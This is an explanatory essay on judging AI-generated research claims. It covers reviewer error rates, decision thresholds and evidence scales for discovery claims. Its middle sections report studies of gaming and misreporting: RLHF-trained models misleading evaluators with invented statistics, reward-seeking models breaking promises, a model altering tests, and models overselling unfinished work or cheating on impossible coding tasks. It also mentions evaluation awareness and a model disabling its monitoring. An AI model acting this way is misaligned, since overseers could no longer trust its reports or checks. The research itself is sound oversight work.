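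Finally, the report should list each unresolved objection and why it was left unresolved, so that readers can see how hard the critics tried and where to look next. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes research agents whose critic raised 21 to 26 points per run. The agents adopted most of these points and recorded the rest. The critic never changed which research question they chose, but it improved how they studied it. In one run, it pointed out that a supposed finding followed from the mathematics and so was not a finding.

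### Claims without witnesses

Adversarial review works best for mathematics and computer code, where a false claim often has a short refutation. Even in these fields, some false claims may not have one. One counterexample refutes "every number of this kind has the property", but to refute "some number has the property", a critic would have to show that no number has it, which may take a proof as long and difficult as the one under review.

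In laboratory science, critics may need an experiment that nobody has run to show that a claim is wrong. *RSI for Science* points out that tests of empirical claims are noisy, slow, costly and sometimes destructive. If the claim is that a gene helps cells repair their DNA, critics can quickly show that someone mislabelled the samples or used the wrong statistical test. Showing that the gene has no such role would take new experiments, and one negative result might only mean that the experiment was too small.

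Critics can decisively refute the forecast that an AI model will not disable its own monitoring only if the model does disable it, so until then they have to rely on simulations. A defender can reply that a simulation was unrealistic, and the adjudicator may have no way to tell whether the defender is right.

For some conceptual and moral claims, people may not agree on what counts as a witness to an error. Suppose a proposed definition of agency implies that a thermostat is an agent. One philosopher may take this as a counterexample, while another accepts that thermostats are very simple agents. Critics can still expose contradictions and hidden assumptions in the argument for the definition. But if an adjudicator upholds the thermostat objection, we mainly learn which philosopher the adjudicator agrees with.

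## When persuasive claims are rewarded instead of correct ones

Evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one set of claims and rely on those rates when it judges others. The rates can change once developers use the judge's verdicts to train an AI system or to choose which of its reports to publish. Training removes the errors the judge notices, so most of the remaining errors are ones it misses.

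Suppose a system's reports contain 100 kinds of error, and a reviewer can spot 90 of them. If developers train the system until the reviewer stops objecting, those 90 kinds disappear and the reports improve, but the reviewer can't spot any of the ten that remain. The system may also learn to replace an error it can't fix with one the reviewer won't see, which earns the same approval as a fix without making the report more accurate.

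Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and argue that it will make errors harder to find in research done by AI than in research done by humans. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but training can fit a model to that approval much more closely. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned approval, whether or not it deserved to.

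In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 claims are true. Suppose training triples the share of false claims that pass the judge.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false claims that pass | 10% | 30% |
| False claims that pass (of 980) | 98 | 294 |
| True claims that pass (of 20) | 18 | 18 |
| All claims that pass | 116 | 312 |
| Chance that a passing claim is true | 15.5% | 5.8% |

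The approval rate nearly triples, although the system finds no more true claims than before. If evaluators applied the formula for correcting a judge's errors with the error rates from before training, they would estimate that 26.5% of claims are true, when the share is still 2%. Evaluators therefore need to retest the judge after training, using false claims that the newly trained system produced.

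### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model to give answers people prefer. People rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

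The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They could consult the passage and run the programs on their own tests.

Wen and colleagues tried two sources of ratings for the questions, one collected for this task and one from general comparisons of chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators fairly well, because they mostly relied on a few simple tests.

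| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the ratings collected for the task, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column compares only cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

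After training, the model defended its wrong answers more consistently, sometimes with invented statistics. Its programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become careless.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs when other researchers deliberately trained a model to write them, but it did little better than guessing in Wen and colleagues' study. A detector's success at catching deliberately trained deception is therefore weak evidence that it will catch errors that arise from ordinary training.

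The models were small by today's standards. Evaluators had only three minutes, too little time to read the whole passage, so the results apply best to hurried reviewers. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, less than the tripling in the 1,000-claim example. If the approval rate for wrong claims in that example rose from 10% to 16%, about 10% of passing claims would be true, which is a smaller fall than tripling causes but still a large one.

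### Learning what the grader rewards

Developers now train models on many tasks with automatic graders, such as programs that test code. A model might learn to do whatever it expects a grader to reward, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is difficult to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

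Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the influence of a model's grader from that of its users by changing what the model expected each to prefer. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style its grader prefers, the model gives the grader more weight than the users. Documents about the grader alone would have left the result ambiguous, since a model might infer that users want the same thing.

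Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more strongly on average. The balance between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

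| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. It could evidently keep promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. An evaluator who found it honest in a test that rewarded honesty would have learned little about how it behaves elsewhere.

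Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to alter the tests. On one choice of coding style, the grader's preference shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. The corresponding shifts for another model, Kimi K2.5, were only 2 and 15 points.

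The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. Training on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. Still, evaluators could adapt the design to research. They could train one copy of a research agent on documents that describe reviewers as preferring striking results, and another on documents that describe them as preferring cautious ones, then have both analyse the same data. If their conclusions differed, neither would deserve much trust. Telling an agent what reviewers prefer would be easier, but a capable model may recognise this as a test, so an unchanged conclusion would prove little.

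### Overselling unfinished work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in his own work on large tasks that were hard to check. The models often stopped early, reported success and played down whatever was missing. In one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some extensions. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report.

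Greenblatt had not seen the models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. One model built a set of questions that gave away part of their own solutions. It presented a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, but identified it as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. Evaluators can therefore learn something by asking a claimant what it left out and what is wrong with its work. Greenblatt also found that AI reviewers noticed cheating more often when he told them which kind to look for.

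He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious. But this is a guess, and he acknowledges that dishonesty is sometimes hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. He also gives the models unusually difficult tasks, so his experience may not be typical.

Developers' own measurements show that the behaviour is real, though the tests differ too much to rank the models. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Greenblatt puts Claude Mythos Preview's rate of cheating on impossible tasks at about 20%, despite clear instructions not to cheat.

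Later models do better on some of these measures. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, in which the model summarised its coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task, but is less honest under pressure and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if the harm seems low. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings from 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, in which recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that take almost no effort.

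A low failure rate in a test may not carry over to ordinary work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test conversations, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

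Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Many of the discovery claims that nobody can check involve such tasks.

Most of this evidence is about coding or question answering. Wen and colleagues trained models only on those tasks, Højmark and colleagues mainly tested coding, and the cheating rates also come from coding. The evidence about research itself comes from Greenblatt's account and the earlier audit of 135 AI-written papers, about half of which claimed work the agent had not done. The audit shows that overselling is common in research reports, but not that training for approval caused it. That explanation is plausible, but for research claims it is still inferred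 from other tasks. Replacing human reviewers with AI ones would not remove the risk, since AI tools for vetting papers can also be fooled, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

A model can learn to overstate its case even from a grader that never makes a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to right-or-wrong grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit.

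Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the rule in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for an error is:

t ÷ (1 − t)

For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. Someone who is right with probability c expects c − 9 × (1 − c) points from answering, which is positive only if c exceeds 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Average score with right-or-wrong grading | Average score with a 9-point penalty |
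|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −7 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −4 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

"I don't know" scores zero in both columns. Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because the right penalty depends on the use, and a model can't adjust its caution to an unstated threshold.

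The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model looks better. On factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 answers "I don't know" less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right and more wrong answers. Anthropic found their net scores too close to tell apart. Right-or-wrong grading would favour Mythos 5.1, while a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer would probably favour Mythos 5.

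A system evaluating a possible discovery can say "I don't know" by reporting that the data do not settle the question. Rewarding that report over a wrong claim would discourage weak claims, but the system might then leave out an idea with a 10% chance of being right, which could still be worth an experiment. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep such ideas. The model states its confidence along with its answer, and its reward combines a point for being right with the Brier score of that confidence. If the Brier score is subtracted, a wrong answer loses 0.64 points at 80% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. A model therefore scores best when it reports unlikely ideas with low confidence. In the paper's question-answering experiments, this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

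Both methods need someone who knows the right answer. If a judge decides instead, the penalty falls only on errors that the judge catches. Suppose the judge accepts every true claim, along with a share m of the false ones. With the 9-point penalty, making a claim pays whenever the claimant's confidence is above:

(9 − 10m) ÷ (10 − 10m)

With a perfect judge, a claim is worth making only if it has more than a 90% chance of being true. This threshold falls to 86% if the judge passes 30% of false claims, and to 50% if it passes 80%. Once the judge passes 90% of false claims, any claim with some chance of being true is worth making. Training against the judge tends to increase the share of false claims it passes, so a penalty that is strict enough at the start may become too lenient.

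### Changing what earns the reward

Developers can reward evidence that others can trace and check, instead of a convincing conclusion. This discourages invented figures and gives auditors something to examine. But a system can meet the requirement by selecting real evidence that favors its conclusion. Wen and colleagues found models that supported wrong answers with passages picked from the text. A reader could trace those passages without discovering what the model had left out. Similarly, the agents in *TruthInsightBench* scored well on traceable evidence but poorly on controls and rival explanations.

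Developers might do better to reward tests that could have refuted the claim. But if they give credit only when a test supports the claim, a system has a reason to choose tests it expects to pass. Greenblatt noticed that models seemed reluctant to run broad tests that might expose a flaw, and preferred narrow ones that were almost certain to succeed. Developers could instead give credit for running a test that someone else chose in advance, whatever the result.

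Another safeguard is to keep the final judges out of training. Developers train the system on some judges' verdicts and reserve other judges for the decision that matters, since the reserved judges may catch errors that the first group would miss. They can do this only if their blind spots are different, which keeping them separate does not guarantee. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the training used only an imitation of human judgement, not the evaluators themselves. The model still misled the evaluators because they shared the weaknesses that the imitation had captured.

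Reserved judges also lose their independence if developers keep consulting them. A company that tries 20 versions of a system and releases the one its reserved judges like best has used those judges for selection, even if it never trained the system on their verdicts. Greenblatt raises a similar worry about companies that repeatedly adjust models to improve their scores on a few measures of good behaviour. The remedy is to use reserved judges rarely and replace them periodically, which is difficult when few people have the necessary expertise.

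Delayed rewards remove the need for a judge when an experiment, a proof or later events will settle a claim. The system is rewarded only once the answer is known, so a persuasive report brings no advantage unless the claim holds up. But a drug trial may take years, and by then developers will have replaced the model that proposed the drug. A system could also learn to favour claims that are too vague to fail or too expensive for anyone to test, because those are never penalised. Randomly choosing which claims to test and defining success in advance would reduce that incentive. Greenblatt raises a more serious concern, that much more capable systems might learn to tamper with the later outcome or the record of it.

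These approaches work best together because their gaps differ. For a claim about a gene, developers could reward traceable evidence immediately, reserve a laboratory's verdict for the final decision, and reward the result of a replication later. For a proposed definition of agency, no later result will settle the question, and the reserved judges may disagree. Debate and peer prediction, covered in earlier sections, can supply a reward in such cases, but each can fail when the participants share an error or can't find one.

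### When persuasion tracks the truth

Not every convincing claim deserves distrust. True claims are often easier to defend than false ones, because their evidence fits together and most objections to them have answers. Scientists have always had to persuade each other, and physics has still made great progress. In the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, hearing two AIs argue made human judges much more accurate.

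Wen and colleagues also found some support for this view. When they rewarded models for correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The models were therefore able to become more accurate, but the flawed reward had let them win approval without doing so.

A convincing argument is weaker evidence when false claims often come with equally convincing arguments. In the 1,000-claim example, a pass multiplied the odds that a claim was true by 9 before training but only by 3 afterwards. If a system can argue equally well for anything, its arguments multiply the odds by 1, so they provide no evidence.

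Persuasiveness is a better guide to correctness when judges can verify the facts an argument relies on, as they could with the marked quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates. Judges also need enough time to check, and it helps if a capable opponent can reply and the claimant loses something when an error is found. A claim that a gene helps cells repair their DNA can meet these conditions if other laboratories have the data and a reason to check it. A forecast that a powerful model will leave its monitoring switched on meets fewer of them. Judges can check the results of past simulations but not the inference from those results to a real deployment, and a persuasive argument would most easily mislead them about that inference.

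## Deciding what to do with a claim, and how to report it

After these checks, an evaluator usually has a probability, or a range of probabilities, that the claim is true. A 15% chance may be enough to justify acting on the claim in one case and far too low in another, depending on what acting would gain if the claim is true and lose if it is false.

### How probable is probable enough?

Suppose that acting on a claim gains B if it is true and loses C if it is false, compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting gains p × B − (1 − p) × C on average. This is positive when p × (B + C) is greater than C, so it pays to act when:

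p > C ÷ (B + C)

A laboratory might spend 1 unit on a follow-up experiment that would bring a net gain of 30 units if the claim is true. The experiment is worth running if the claim's chance of being true is above 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%. If the laboratory followed up 100 claims that each had a 5% chance of being true, it would on average gain 150 units from five true claims and lose 95 on the rest.

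Suppose a company is considering an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a powerful AI model, based on a report's claim that the model is safe. If the step gains 1 when the claim is true and loses 30 when it is false, the threshold is 30 ÷ 31, or about 97%. Even a 90% chance is too low, since 100 such decisions would gain 90 and lose 300. Overlapping evidence rarely reaches a threshold this high. The ten safety papers described earlier share one theory and can multiply the odds by at most 20, which would raise a 50% chance to only about 95%.

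The company should also count losses that fall on other people. If it counts only its own, it will set the threshold too low.

Doctors have used this reasoning since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find the right threshold for tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment put it at about 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. Regret may explain part of the gap, because doctors seem to mind causing harm more than failing to prevent it. In a Rwandan study, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The doctors may also have been weighing real costs that the simpler calculation left out, so the gap doesn't prove them wrong, but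 it is still a good reason to write down B and C before trusting a gut feeling about how much proof is enough.

The threshold can vary widely even for one disease. One study inferred doctors' thresholds from their decisions in invented cases of patients with HIV and suspected tuberculosis. For hospital patients, the threshold was about 3% if they were unstable and 80% if they were stable and could wait.

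### When another check is worth its cost

An evaluator can often run another check before deciding. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the basic rule that a test is useful only if its result is likely to change what people do.

Suppose acting on a claim gains 10 if it is true and loses 10 if it is false, so the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the claim is true. The available check passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

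| Chance that the claim is true | Average gain from the best choice without the check | Average gain from acting only if the claim passes | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 (do nothing) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 (do nothing) | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 (either choice) | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 (act) | 7 | 1 |
| 95% | 9 (act) | 8.5 | 0 |

The check is most useful when the claim's prior probability of being true is near the threshold for acting, because the result can then change the decision. At a prior of 5%, the evaluator should do nothing even if the claim passes, since it is still probably false, and at 95% the evaluator should act even if the claim fails, since it is still probably true.

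If t is the share of true claims that pass and f the share of false ones, the check can change the decision only when p lies between these limits:

- lower limit: f × C ÷ (f × C + t × B)
- upper limit: (1 − f) × C ÷ ((1 − f) × C + (1 − t) × B)

In the table, the limits are 10% and 90%. For the laboratory follow-up, with a threshold of 3%, they are about 0.4% and 23%, so a claim with a 25% chance of being true should go straight to the experiment. For the irreversible step, they are about 77% and 99.6%. A claim that starts at 50% reaches only 90% after passing one check, which is too low to act on, but passing two independent checks would raise it to almost 99%. Evaluators should therefore consider all the checks they could run before dismissing the first as useless. If a check costs money or causes harm, the range in which it is worth running is narrower, because its benefit must outweigh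 that cost or harm.

Evaluators who don't know a check's error rates can still calculate the most that any check could be worth. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this the expected value of perfect information, meaning the average benefit of removing all uncertainty. For the claim at 50% in the table, it is 5, because half the time the evaluator would learn that the claim is true and gain 10. For the claim at 5%, it is 0.5. An experiment that costs more than the value for its claim isn't worth running, however accurate it is.

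### Sharing out scarce laboratory time

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that when ideas are easy to generate, the backlog may just move to laboratory testing. A laboratory then has to choose which claims to test, and the most exciting or most probable claim may be the wrong choice.

Suppose the first test of the claim at 50% takes four days and the test of the claim at 20% takes half a day. The first is worth 4, or 1 per day, and the second is worth 1, or 2 per day, so the laboratory should start with the second. It should not test the claim at 95%, however interesting, because no result of this test would change what anyone does. A larger stake can reverse the order, since the value of a test grows in proportion to B and C. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes a similar point about rare events with serious consequences, which may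 deserve attention even when an experiment would teach scientists only a little.

This way of choosing conflicts with the earlier advice to test claims at random, because claims near a threshold aren't typical of a system's claims overall. A laboratory can spend most of its time on the most valuable tests and reserve a small share for random picks, which give it an unbiased estimate of the system's reliability.

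Experts who review long reports face the same choice on a smaller scale. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows that padding an unreliable report with well-supported statements makes it more likely to pass a partial check and makes the pass less informative. For example, if a report has ten statements and two are false, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss both false ones 22% of the time. If the report has 40 statements and two are false, the same check will miss both 76% of the time. Reviewers should start with the statements that the decision depends on.

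### Seven levels of evidence for life elsewhere

Evaluators need to report an uncertain result without making it sound either proved or worthless. Astronomers have long had this problem with claims of extraterrestrial life. As *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches* (2026) recounts, the New York Times announced in a 1906 headline that there was life on Mars, based on supposed canals. In 1996, a team led by David McKay argued that features of a Martian meteorite, ALH84001, were evidence of ancient microbes. Other scientists gradually found explanations that did not involve life.

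In *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* (2021), NASA scientists Green, Hoehler and colleagues blamed part of the trouble on treating each result as a yes or a no. They proposed the seven-level Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale. The last column of the table adapts the scale to the claim that a gene helps cells repair their DNA.

| Level | Evidence for life | Equivalent for the gene claim |
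|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists detect a possible sign of life | An AI agent finds slower repair in cells without the gene |
| 2 | They rule out contamination | Auditors rule out mislabelled samples and faulty code |
| 3 | They show that life could produce the sign in that environment | Biologists know a way in which the gene could affect repair |
| 4 | They show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there | Known rivals, such as slower cell division, do not explain the difference |
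| 5 | They find a second, independent sign | Putting the gene back restores the repair |
| 6 | They rule out explanations that others proposed after the announcement | Critics' new explanations also fail |
| 7 | Follow-up observations confirm a predicted sign of life | Another laboratory confirms a prediction in new cells |

Green and colleagues thought the meteorite could have reached level 3. On that reading, McKay's team made useful progress but fell well short of a discovery, and the team's critics added to that progress. A result can also move down the scale, for example if someone later finds contamination.

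The most serious criticism concerns level 4. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues argue in *Confidence of Life Detection* that ruling out every known alternative means little if hardly anyone has looked for alternatives. In 1957, the astronomer William Sinton took a pattern in light from Mars as strong evidence of plant life, but researchers later traced it to heavy hydrogen in Earth's atmosphere. Level 4 could therefore mean very high confidence in a well-studied field and very low confidence in a new one.

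Vickers and colleagues prefer the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's method, which combines the strength of the evidence with the extent of agreement among experts. If experts have not had time to examine a claim, evaluators should report that it is too early to say. This is a sensible default for surprising AI claims too, but agreement among ten AI models should not count as agreement among ten experts.

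Adrian Lenardic and colleagues at Rice University doubted that a numerical scale would help at all, arguing in 2023 that it could not correct the exaggerated language that scientists and journalists use. The National Academies' *Communication of a Life Detection Result* (2022) found such scales useful as a common language but opposed making them compulsory, partly because they could become a barrier to newcomers.

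NASA itself has been cautious about assigning levels. When NASA (2025) announced that spots on a Martian rock might be a sign of ancient microbes, its press release described the CoLD scale but did not give the rock a level. The acting head of the agency called the find "the closest we have ever come to discovering life on Mars", while the project scientist said that explanations not involving life remained possible. A stated level would have helped readers reconcile these statements.

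### Asking the questions in the right order

After a 2021 workshop, a large group of astrobiologists proposed five questions instead of seven levels. The questions are whether the signal is real, whether scientists have identified it correctly, whether something other than life could have caused it, whether life would be likely to produce it there, and whether independent evidence agrees.

Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, applied the questions to a distant planet. Another team had reported signs of dimethyl sulfide or a related gas, which living things produce on Earth. Much of the debate was about whether other gases could explain the same signal, but Stevenson and colleagues first asked whether there was a signal. They found that the planet's measured spectrum changed markedly with how they grouped neighbouring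 wavelengths. With their preferred grouping, 87.5% of their analyses did not favour the gases, and they concluded that the pattern came from noise in the instrument. This check resembles the robustness tests described earlier, and they made it before any argument about biology.

A scale for AI claims would need to record several things that the CoLD levels leave out. An agent that tried 200 analyses and one that tried a single analysis could both report a level 1 result, so the report should include the number of attempts beside the level. At level 4, it should record who searched for rival explanations and for how long. At levels 5 to 7, it should record whether the people or models that checked the claim were independent of the claimant. The report should also rate novelty and autonomy separately.

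Some claims, such as the proposed definition of agency and the forecast about a model's monitoring, may never reach the top level. The report should state the highest level such a claim could reach. Otherwise, readers may assume that an untestable claim just hasn't been tested yet.

### The Refutability Gap

Outsiders also need enough information to challenge a claim. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that they often lack it. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, applies Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be open to refutation to reports that language models can reason their way to new science. He has four main complaints:

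- Nobody outside the company can search a model's training data, so nobody can confirm that a finding is new.
- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment.
- Reports usually omit the transcript, which would show how much the people contributed. A transcript of one chat may not be enough, because some models carry summaries over from others.
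- Researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved without AI.

Mossel's main example is a 2025 project in which a team including Terence Tao used Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems and the limited time frame. But he objects that the team did not publish the full history of prompts and failures or the total computing cost, and that ideas could have passed between people working in parallel.

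Mossel proposes that a discovery credited to an AI system should count as scientifically valid only if four things are public: the code used to train the model, its training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

Readers don't need to know how a model was trained to believe its result, because anyone can check a proof in Lean and any suitably equipped laboratory can test a claim about a gene. Asking for training details makes more sense when the claim is about the AI, such as that it found something new without help. The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system is hard to settle partly because outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

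Releasing models and data also raises practical objections. Companies treat both as trade secrets, and some of the data may be private or under copyright. Publishing a powerful model could help people misuse it, and the release could not be undone. Even searchable data would not settle every question of novelty because, as Mossel acknowledges, the same idea may appear in another language or in different words. His four items also don't fully address his own complaint, because a log of the exchanges that led to a discovery may omit failed attempts.

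A smaller set of disclosures would meet much of the need. The claimant could name the exact version of the model, keep a working copy, and archive every transcript, including those of failed attempts. An independent auditor could search the training data under a confidentiality agreement and report what was there. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than trusting the company alone.

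### A one-page report

The form below records the information a reader needs to use or challenge a claim. The example and the protein in it, LKX3, are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Exact claim** | Blocking LKX3 reduces collagen production by at least 20% in lung cells from people with pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The claim does not cover patients' health. |
| **Evidence audited** | Auditors traced all the main figures to the logs and reran the analysis. One laboratory blocked LKX3 in cells from six donors and measured a 31% reduction. Nobody has searched the model's training data for earlier reports. |
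| **Number of attempts** | The agent compared 140 proteins in diseased and healthy lungs and proposed three as targets. The laboratory tested only LKX3, once. The claimant has archived the model version and all transcripts. |
| **Probability range** | 32% to 69%. Depending on the reference class, 5% to 20% of similar proposals are true, and an experiment like this one passes about 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. |
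| **Open objections** | The blocking compound also affects a related protein. All six donors came from one hospital. |
| **What would refute it** | Scientists remove the LKX3 gene from the cells of 20 new donors, and the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction in collagen lies below 20%. |
| **Date of review** | 4 December 2026. The next review is due when the gene-removal results arrive, or on 1 June 2027 if that is sooner. |

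The first entry keeps readers from mistaking a claim about cells for a claim about a cure. The probability is a range because evaluators disagree about the reference class, and its entry includes the underlying figures so that readers can substitute their own. The review date matters because support for a claim can weaken without a new experiment, for example if auditors find a fault in the model that produced it.

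Readers can then compare the range with the threshold for their own decision. If the gene-removal experiment costs 1 and may gain 30, it is worth running even at 32%. Suppose a drug company that starts a development programme would gain 6 on average if the claim is true, allowing for later failures, and lose 4 if it is false. Its threshold is 40%, which lies inside the range, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to start.

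The gene-removal experiment could settle their disagreement. If it is independent of the first experiment and has the same error rates, a pass would raise the range to 81–95%, and a failure would lower it to 5–20%. In either case, the two people would agree on what to do, so the company should wait for the result unless the delay would cost more than the experiment is worth.
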